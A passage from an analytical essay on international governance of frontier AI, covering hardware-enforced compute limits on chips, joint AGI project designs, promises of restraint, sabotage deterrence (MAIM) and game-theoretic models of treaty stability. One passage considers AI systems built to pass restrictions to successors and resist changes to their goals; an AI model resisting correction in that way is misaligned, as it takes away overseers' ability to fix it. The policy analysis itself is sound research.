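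In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a design without this weakness. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin intended this as a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. A state could not stop its rival's chips without also stopping its own, which would make the design less useful for bargaining but would discourage frivolous threats.

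Requiring only one signature for an extension prevents blackmail but makes cheating easier. One state could publicly sign a stricter ruleset and then secretly sign an extension of the old one for a hidden data centre. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips prove which version they are running, but a government could say that the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting rulesets. They leave the details to future research.

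A fallback ruleset, which would define a baseline of computation that chips could always run, would make any shutdown less severe. If the baseline covered most everyday uses of AI, a refusal to sign would mainly stop research and development, so the broad veto would work much like the narrow one. States might also be more willing to accept being outvoted with this baseline in place. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept losing its frontier research indefinitely, and they expect the baseline to be too difficult to implement on early devices.

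Another safeguard is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never stricter. Making updates optional could achieve this, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. A ratchet would protect owners from abusive new rules, but it would also prevent anyone from tightening the rules in response to a new danger or making owners repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie think it might suit a world that had banned most large computations after a serious AI accident and was allowing them again one type at a time. It would suit a balance of power less well, because states could never lower a cap they had set too high.

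The effect of a deadlock also depends on whether the existing rules continue or expire by default. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives the United States and China the first two seats on an executive council. The council can take new action only by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of a technical body that sets the detailed limits. The treaty does not provide for joint AI development. If the two countries disagreed, the existing limits would presumably stay in force, whereas under an expiring ruleset the same disagreement could stop the chips from working.

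### One project instead of several

States could avoid much of this bargaining by moving all frontier development into one shared project. FlexHEGs would help show that nobody was training a frontier model elsewhere, though Aarne and Petrie point out that members would not need them to check their joint work. Controlled deployment could deliver the finished models to members. A joint project could also spread the knowledge that controlled deployment withholds, provided every member's scientists worked on the important parts.

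The most detailed plan is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It follows the model of Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought chose this precedent over the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*). The table compares the plan with three alternatives. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a company with shareholders around the world and compares it with a project run like CERN. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other institutions, an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

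| Project | Members | Control | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders, all US allies or the US itself; others, including China, may join | The US decides most questions; major ones need wider consent | Profits for investors, with a share for other cooperative states |
| Open investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide, including rival governments | Company board, voting shareholders and the host government | Dividends and access to products |
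| CERN for AGI (as Bostrom describes it) | Western allies, or all major states | Joint control by governments | Potentially shared more equally |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US, its allies and companies | Led by the US | Would go first to the partners |

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning they had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that most of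 the benefit comes from letting other countries influence a few important decisions, and that a plan that went further would be less likely to win American support.

The two-thirds vote might not constrain Washington, because companies could buy shares but would not get votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, and four allies would have to refuse together to block a decision.

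China's position would be weaker still. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes that Washington would refuse, and leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Even if China bought all 23 per cent, it would fall short of the one-third needed to block a major decision. Members would also need the project's permission to train models above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The plan aims for at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, with training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It might restrain the United States in its dealings with its allies, but Beijing could see it as the growing lead that a balance of power guarantee is supposed to prevent.

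The history of Intelsat gives some reason for concern about a joint AGI project. As Bostrom notes, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival satellite system called Intersputnik. Intersputnik did little harm, but a rival AGI project would restart the race.

The company Bostrom proposes would let China buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent. He thinks this might make a rival less desperate to compete but would not currently persuade it to stop. The host government could still forbid the company to sell its best products abroad, and dividends would not help China defend itself. A CERN for AGI that included every major state would come closer to guaranteeing a balance of power. Bostrom doubts such a project could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, or match the speed of private companies. He also thinks the United States and China are currently very far from closing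 their own programmes in favour of a joint one.

Every joint project also needs a way to stop its host from seizing it. Forethought would put half of the computing power in the United States, give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches, and encrypt the models so that six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough countries send them signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, it would take six of them to stop the project by withholding their messages. A host government would try to remove such a switch, so the switch would need the same protection against tampering as a flexHEG device.

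### States outside the main blocs

Most countries do not make advanced chips and could not realistically become approvers on their own. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat, so that a new ruleset would need their collective signature. This would give them real influence, but they would have to agree on how to use it. If the seat required unanimity, any member, even the smallest, could block new rules for the whole world. Under majority voting, a major power could control the seat by persuading a majority of its members.

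Forethought's proposal would give these countries benefits instead of control. States in good standing could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and rely on a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of the 10 per cent equity share would be divided equally between countries and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, one with 2 per cent of their combined population would receive about 0.13 per cent of the equity. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so most countries would have no seat unless they also bought shares. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, which would put heavy pressure on a poor country to accept the terms.

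The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield's plan includes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT, according to Ansari's summary. Participating states would presumably receive chips instead of help with nuclear power.

Third states may also be able to choose between institutions. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts Western agreements, which bring together countries committed to democracy and human rights, with a Chinese-backed organisation that is open to all and emphasises sovereignty and development. A country excluded from an American-led project might find the Chinese-backed organisation more attractive. If many such countries joined it, a project founded to create a monopoly could instead divide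 the world into two camps.

### The risk of abuse

A system that can stop a rival's dangerous training run can also stop a newspaper, an opposition party or a company the government dislikes from using AI. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments could abuse such a system. They consider verification the least dangerous form, because a chip's owner would always know what the chip was reporting and could refuse to report it. A ruleset gives governments more power, and licences give them the most, because an official can withhold a licence from a particular user.

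Aarne and Petrie propose safeguards that include using national laws or constitutions to limit the system to international security, and keeping enforcement out of personal devices. Several states would have to agree on any new rule. Licences, by contrast, could require a signature from only one of several major states, so a chip would stop running only if all of them refused. This would protect users well but remove the mutual veto, since each state could license its own chips. An agreement could avoid this conflict by requiring every state's signature for frontier training and only one for ordinary use.

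Requiring several governments to agree protects states from one another more than it protects citizens from their governments. The US and Chinese governments, for example, might both want to suppress a model that exposed official secrets. The best protection then would be the baseline of permitted computation, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. If small clusters could always run anything, governments could not use the chips to censor small models everywhere.

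Petrie and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to check how a government uses its licensing power. A chip owner can show that a licence exists by producing it. It is harder to prove that a government has not secretly issued one, but such proof would matter to a rival that wanted to know whether a supposedly disabled data centre was still running.

A joint project would concentrate power even more, because a few officials might control the only frontier model. Bostrom notes that Congress had very little oversight of the Manhattan Project and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member has reason to fear the others and will demand checks. Forethought would also forbid the project from building an AI loyal to any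 one country or person.

Aarne and Petrie answer the general worry by arguing that governments convinced that AI is dangerous will control it anyway, and that flexHEGs could make this control more private and more international. That is plausible for governments that already monitor chips closely. The devices might give officials in other governments a power they would otherwise lack.

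## How does this differ from restraint by the leading state, or from threats of sabotage?

Every scheme described so far would stop any one state from gaining a decisive advantage. A leading state might prefer to keep its lead and promise not to abuse it, while a lagging state might prefer to threaten cyberattacks or missile strikes against any foreign project that gets too far ahead. Neither approach depends on shared hardware controls on the world's chips, so both may look easier than a balance of power guarantee.

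A guarantee of the balance of power takes effect before any state has a decisive advantage, whereas restraint only limits how the leading state uses one. A lagging state that relies on restraint therefore has to trust the leader when it is least able to resist.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it acquired AI that made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". In their view, restraint toward China would serve the United States' own interests, because a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a war.

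Patell and Guest see two difficulties. One is that power shifts, as in the commitment problem Fearon described, so a penalty that looks severe now may look trivial later. The other is that intentions change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same officials may grow more ambitious as domination becomes achievable.

A state can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost by when the state incurs them and whether its later conduct affects their size.

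| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Would it stop an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would enforce | Only if the penalty exceeds the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models respect other states' sovereignty | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Funding for the same research every year | No |
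| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Assets left with a third party | Only if the deposit exceeds the gain from domination |

An example with invented numbers shows why sunk costs fail to prove a leader's good intentions. Peace is worth 0 to the leader, and a preventive war is worth −3. An aggressive leader would gain 10 from dominating its rival, while a restrained leader would gain nothing from it. The laggard attacks any leader that does not incur the sunk cost.

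A restrained leader will pay up to 3, because at any higher price it would prefer the war. An aggressive leader will pay up to 13, because the payment avoids a war and then lets it collect its 10. An aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained leader would make, so the laggard learns nothing from the payment. Instalment costs have the same weakness.

By contrast, a penalty of 11 that applied only to a leader who broke the promise would reduce the value of trampling to 10 − 11 = −1, so even an aggressive leader would keep its word. The laggard still could not tell which kind of leader it faced, but it would no longer need to.

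However, a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the state that broke it, but a state that dominated them might not care. And if AI raised the gain from 10 to 100, a penalty of 11 would no longer deter anyone.

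The leader's intentions may also change. Suppose the laggard believes that the present leader is sincere, but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. In Patell and Guest's model, the laggard refrains from attacking only if *p* is no greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, *p* must be 10 per cent or less. A 6 per cent chance of an aggressive government at each of two presidential elections would exceed that limit, because the combined chance is almost 12 per cent.

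That calculation assumes the laggard is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a real government would be much less sure. If Beijing saw an even chance that such an advantage was possible, and an even chance that the United States would then get it first, the danger would be a quarter as large. Beijing could then tolerate a 40 per cent chance that Washington would turn aggressive. It might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

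This case for restraint depends heavily on uncertainty about whether the United States will gain an advantage, which is both a strength and a weakness. If the evidence for a coming American advantage grew, China would need much more reassurance, and the United States would have more to gain from breaking its promise.

### Taking the option away

The leading state could also try to make trampling impossible, or at least very difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that cannot design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that can do these things but refuse to, no matter who asks.

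Developers do not yet know how to make a model refuse reliably. China would also have to confirm that every model it knew about had the restriction and that no secret models existed. Ruling out secret models might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. The United States would then have accepted much of the inspection that a compute cap requires, while China would still be falling behind.

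A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people later turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the restriction on to the next. That would mean building systems that resist changes to their goals, whereas safety researchers want to be able to correct a system that goes wrong. Someone could also use the same method to lock in bad principles.

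### What the United States could do

Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. The US government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Public rules could govern changes to this part, and auditors could monitor government models that lacked it. A determined government could still ignore the rules, but doing so secretly would be harder.

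Other measures would limit the people who decide whether to use force. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty. Congress could insist on fuller reports about the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes, known as Special Access Programs, and require the president to consult it before attacking another state.

Current US law is poorly suited to preventing a fast attack. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses limited force without asking Congress must report it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. An AI-enabled first strike might be over before the report was due. A reform bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A brief attack by autonomous machines might meet neither condition. New rules could also backfire, because a public debate about restraining AI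 weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close.

A more ambitious measure would put American AI chips in escrow abroad. The United States would house a significant number of its chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely for training and inference. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. Chips suit this purpose better than money because a state could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them. If it had deposited money instead, it could wait until it got the money back and then attack.

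The arrangement resembles the mutual veto over training because a foreign government could stop some of the leader's computers, but it would affect only the chips held abroad, and the leader could build more at home. The two governments would also have to agree on the size of the deposit, and one that seems large today might be trivial in an economy that AI had transformed. An aggressive leader might take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

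Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock such a weapon, and the enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A rule based on location would be simpler, since the weapon would only need to detect its location. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace.

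Another mechanism would punish a first strike automatically, for instance by cutting the power to crucial military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today. An aggressive future administration could reverse most of the measures that the United States might accept now.

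### Sovereignty guarantees

Aarne and Petrie propose a sovereignty guarantee, which falls between restraint and a balance of power. The leading state could keep improving its AI and growing richer, but it would assure other states that this would not threaten their survival. The guarantee would restrict particular technologies or weapons instead of AI capabilities in general.

One version would forbid any technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. States can ban some of these by name. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A ban on technologies that nobody has thought of yet is much harder to write or check. Other states would eventually have to monitor a rival's whole research system to be sure it was not developing a new way to disarm them. If AI systems on flexHEG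 chips did most of the research, the chips could help monitor it. Aarne and Petrie think this makes the task less impossible than it sounds, though still very challenging and potentially quite intrusive.

The other version would forbid deploying powerful non-nuclear weapons for attack, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons. This is traditional arms control, but a flexHEG device might confirm that a weapon's software allowed only defensive use. Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose language model could distinguish attack from defence and would prevent the drone from taking part in an attack. They class this among the most speculative ideas in their report. The distinction is also not always clear, since a strike on a missile launcher inside enemy territory could count as either.

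The problem of unforeseen technologies worsens with time. Suppose a laggard agrees in 2027 to a list of ten forbidden technologies, and the leader keeps to it. In 2035 the leader's AI discovers an eleventh way to disable nuclear missiles. The laggard can ask to add it to the list, but it is now far behind in wealth and technology and has much less to bargain with. It would depend on the leader's goodwill, as it would under restraint.

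The leader and the laggards therefore want different guarantees. A leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, if it could make one credible, because the leader would keep most of the benefits of being ahead. A balance of power guarantee would require the leader to give up or share its technological advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect that laggards may press for a balance of power before their leverage fades.

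Patell and Guest raise a case that blurs these distinctions. Suppose a state has AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage, but flexHEG devices verifiably stop it from turning that AI into strategic capabilities. One could say that the state has avoided gaining an advantage, or that it has gained one and is showing restraint. They think the answer depends partly on how one defines a decisive strategic advantage.

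The laggard's security depends largely on who can remove the restriction. If the leader can unlock its own chips, it can use its advantage whenever it chooses, and the laggard has to rely on its promise not to. If unlocking also requires the laggard's signature, and nobody can break the lock quickly, the leader no longer has that freedom. This second arrangement comes closer to guaranteeing a balance of power, though the leader could still become much richer and might find a route to military power that the restriction doesn't cover.

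### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

A lagging state that trusts neither the leader's promises nor controls built into chips could threaten to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

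The threat is plausible partly because frontier AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. The laboratories have weak security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. A worried state could begin with a cyberattack on a training run, then covertly damage cables or power lines, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Starting with small attacks would show how seriously the state took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

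Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make this threat more orderly. Governments would discuss which activities they consider intolerable, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance. They would gradually add inspections and location checks. The main activity to deter would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The stand-off is meant to last only some years, until states can replace it with something they can verify.

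Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has much the same aim as a balance of power guarantee, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a way to maintain "some balance of power". A hardware veto would avoid the physical damage of sabotage, but the leading state must first agree to install the devices, whereas a lagging state can threaten sabotage without anyone's permission.

MAIM is both a forecast about how states will behave and a recommendation. Oscar Delaney of IAPS tested the forecast by dividing it into three steps, with the United States in the lead:

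| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70 per cent |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60 per cent |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 per cent |

Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). If Delaney's numbers are even roughly right, the chance of a dangerous confrontation is not much smaller than the chance of success.

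### Can states see enough to make the threat work?

Threats of sabotage work only if governments know what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or might mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a state watches 100 foreign projects, two of which are real bids for dominance. Its analysts recognise 90 per cent of real bids and wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary projects. On average, they will raise 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so almost three-quarters of their alarms will be false.

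Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce that danger by encouraging transparency. They are right that a frightened government might attack with or without MAIM. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel obliged to carry it out, so MAIM could make a false alarm more harmful.

Rivals may also not know when to act. IAPS notes that a leader could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say this would take months to years, and that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently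 destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

The cyber example is only partly convincing. Everyone can see when a power grid fails, even if the threshold for retaliation is vague, but a foreign laboratory may make progress without any visible event.

### Would sabotage deter the leader or start a war?

Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined leading state. A state that halts its programme is certain to lose it, but if it continues and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, it still has an even chance of reaching superintelligence. The threat gives it a reason to stop only if an attack would also destroy something else it values, or might lead to a wider war.

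Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a leader that kept going. It could steer the leader towards safer methods and force it to spend resources on protection. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but in making it they concede that the threat might not prevent one.

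Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If a small lead stays small, states have little reason to sabotage each other, and a balance of power guarantee also matters much less.

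The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Each superpower could retaliate after suffering an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first, and Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The leading state might also hurry, because a superintelligence finished in time could help it block the attack.

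Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is not nuclear deterrence and compare it instead to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. On this view, sabotage does not have to be retaliation, and it can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both do, so the Iranian case is weak evidence of how a conflict between them would end.

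MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. According to IAPS, a government that favoured MAIM might build data centres far from cities and military bases, and forgo the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could watch and disrupt its projects without using missiles. A government that preferred to race would do the reverse. Weak security would also help anyone who wanted to steal a model, including terrorists. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters attackers and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. American AI is also spread among many private companies, which would make deliberate vulnerability hard to arrange.

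### Preparing to survive the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of advanced AI, whoever develops it first. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it. It was inspired by developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

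Mueller's earlier chapter in the RAND collection describes ways to protect an AI industry from attack. A state could spread its facilities out, hide or strengthen them, duplicate important equipment and prepare to rebuild what it loses. These measures pose little threat to anyone else, so they are easier to combine with reassurance than new offensive weapons would be. But the state has to pay for most of them before it knows whether an attack will come, and an attacker can look for any part left unprotected.

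Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, also prioritises resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. This would preserve a rough balance through each side's own efforts, without shared limits. Mazarr expects it to work because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields.

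Gradual progress would also help the rideout strategy, because a sudden jump might leave engineers too little time to develop countermeasures. Resilience could increase a laggard's fears, since protecting the leader's data centres from sabotage would remove one of the laggard's few ways to stop the leader. Supporters of MAIM might see those protections as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### Comparing the approaches

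The table compares what each approach requires and how it could fail. The last column matters most to a lagging state, because some failures leave that state much better able to respond than others.

| Approach | Who gives up what | What others must verify | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power guarantee | The leader gives up the chance of a large lead, and all members accept limits, sharing or vetoes | Compute, training runs or models in every member state | One state breaks away, but its rivals start from a similar level |
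| Sovereignty guarantee | The leader gives up certain weapons and research, but keeps its lead | Weapons and research, including kinds that nobody has foreseen | The laggard's deterrent weakens when it is already far behind |
| Restraint | The leader gives up some uses of its advantage, and perhaps leaves a deposit | The leader's intentions, or limits built into its AI and weapons | The leader can dominate, and others may be unable to punish it |
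| MAIM | States give up secure and secret frontier projects | How close each rival is to dominance, at first mainly through spying | A state attacks without cause or misses a real bid, and war may follow |
| Rideout | The state that adopts it pays for resilience and countermeasures | Nothing by agreement, though good intelligence helps | A sudden advance defeats the defences |

A balance of power guarantee requires more of the leader in advance than the other approaches, but it leaves the laggard in the best position if the arrangement breaks down. That advantage would be weaker if the arrangement only capped training runs, because a leader with spare chips could quickly abandon the cap.

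States could combine some of these approaches or use them one after another. They could adopt public pledges and new model specifications long before flexHEG devices are ready. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push governments towards verification, which could later support agreed limits.

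## Would the leader and the laggard join such an agreement and keep it?

To join a balance of power guarantee, the leader would have to give up its chance of a large lead. After signing, each side would also have to resist the temptation to cheat and try to win the race outright. Critics of AI agreements often argue that this temptation would be too strong. Aarne and Petrie test that argument with a small model of two rival states and conclude that an agreement could hold if both governments saw even a fairly small chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race.

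### When does cheating pay?

In the model, each state can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once a state catches its rival cheating, the agreement collapses and both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, because the rough balance of power survives and both avoid the worst risks of AI. Losing the race is worth 0. So is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. Three other numbers decide the result:

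- *U* is the value of winning the race safely, compared with 1 for cooperation.
- *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe.
- *w* is the probability that the first state to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

A state that cheats gets *U* only if the race avoids catastrophe and the state then wins, so it expects *U*(1 − *d*)*w*. It does better to keep the agreement as long as

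*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1.35*w*, so cooperation holds if *w* is below 0.74. A cheater would need odds of about three to one for cheating to be worthwhile. If the rival noticed almost at once, *w* would stay near 0.5 and cheating would be worth only 0.675. A long secret head start might raise *w* to 0.9, which would make cheating worth 1.215.

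Even when *w* is below 0.74, the two states could end up racing, because neither gains by holding back alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other's help. Above 0.74, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would still prefer the agreement to an even race, but each would do better by cheating.

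### A mistake in the threshold

Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that cooperation is stable regardless of *w* once *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*U*, not 1/*U* as they state. The hardest case is a cheat who is certain to win (*w* = 1), where cooperation requires *U*(1 − *d*) < 1.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Published threshold for *d* (1/*U*) | Correct threshold (1 − 1/*U*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 33% |
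| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |

The published rule makes cooperation look harder than it is when *U* is below 2, and much easier than it is when *U* is above 2. With *U* = 4 and *d* = 0.3, for example, the rule implies that nobody would cheat, but a cheat with even odds would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4. The mistake does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes from the inequality itself.

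The corrected threshold still overstates the incentive to cooperate. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state that was sure of winning could give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully. That would lower *d* and could make cheating worthwhile again.

### How much depends on guesses?

Nobody has measured any of these numbers. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 for *U* as a compromise between two views of what states want. If governments valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, *U* would be between 2 and 10. If they mainly wanted to keep what they have, it would be close to 1.

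The figure for *d* is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 per cent because the respondents took possible international cooperation into account and probably left out lesser disasters such as a war over AI. But the model depends on the risk that governments perceive, which the survey did not measure.

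They also admit that treating defeat as no better than extinction is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather lose to other people than to an AI. If defeat is worth 0.3, a cheat's expected payoff is (1 − *d*)[*Uw* + 0.3(1 − *w*)]. At the base values this is 0.9(1.2*w* + 0.3), which is below 1 only if *w* is below about 0.68. The table shows how this limit changes with the assumptions.

| Case | *U* | *d* | Value of defeat | Cooperation holds if *w* is below |
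|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base values | 1.5 | 10% | 0 | 0.74 |
| Less danger | 1.5 | 5% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Milder defeat | 1.5 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| Larger prize | 2 | 10% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Larger prize, more danger | 2 | 33% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Larger prize, milder defeat | 2 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Much larger prize | 3 | 10% | 0 | 0.37 |

With a prize of 2 and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, cooperation is about as secure as it is at the base values. With a prize of 3 and a lower chance of catastrophe, two equal states would rather race openly than sign an agreement, because an even race is worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35 to each. They would also slightly prefer an open race when the prize is 2 and defeat is worth 0.3.

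The model also assumes that the agreement both keeps the rivals level and removes the danger of catastrophe. A balance of power guarantee that only kept them level might do little about the risk of losing control of AI. If catastrophe were just as likely with the agreement as without it, cooperation would be worth 1 − *d*, the danger would cancel out of the inequality, and *w* would have to stay below 1/*U*, or 0.67 at the base value. Fear of catastrophe would then no longer give either side a reason to keep the agreement. The truth probably lies between these cases, because parity should reduce the risk of war, which is part of *d*. Adding safety rules would give both sides more reason to keep the agreement.

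### Would the leader sign?

A state deciding whether to join faces the same choice, except that the leader starts with better odds. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining, so it should refuse. Aarne and Petrie are right that joining could still suit such a leader at plausible values, but it does not at the values they chose. The leader would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or valued winning at less than about 1.39.

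The laggard has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, which makes the race worth 0.27 to it. It would gain 0.73 from an equal agreement, while the leader would lose 0.08. The laggard could therefore make large concessions to the leader and still benefit. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions but do not list any. Candidates from the schemes described earlier include a compute ratio that leaves the leader modestly ahead, payment for the models the leader shares, and a larger stake for the leader in a joint project.

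Such concessions must make cooperation better for the leader than cheating later, not just better than an open race. If a secret head start would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent, cooperation has to be worth more than 1.215 to prevent cheating. A concession that preserves the leader's advantage also keeps its odds of winning high if it breaks the agreement. Regular payments that stop when the leader cheats would avoid part of this problem, but a leader that expected to dominate the world economy might not care about losing them.

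Some recent models suggest that the laggard would be the reluctant party. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win.

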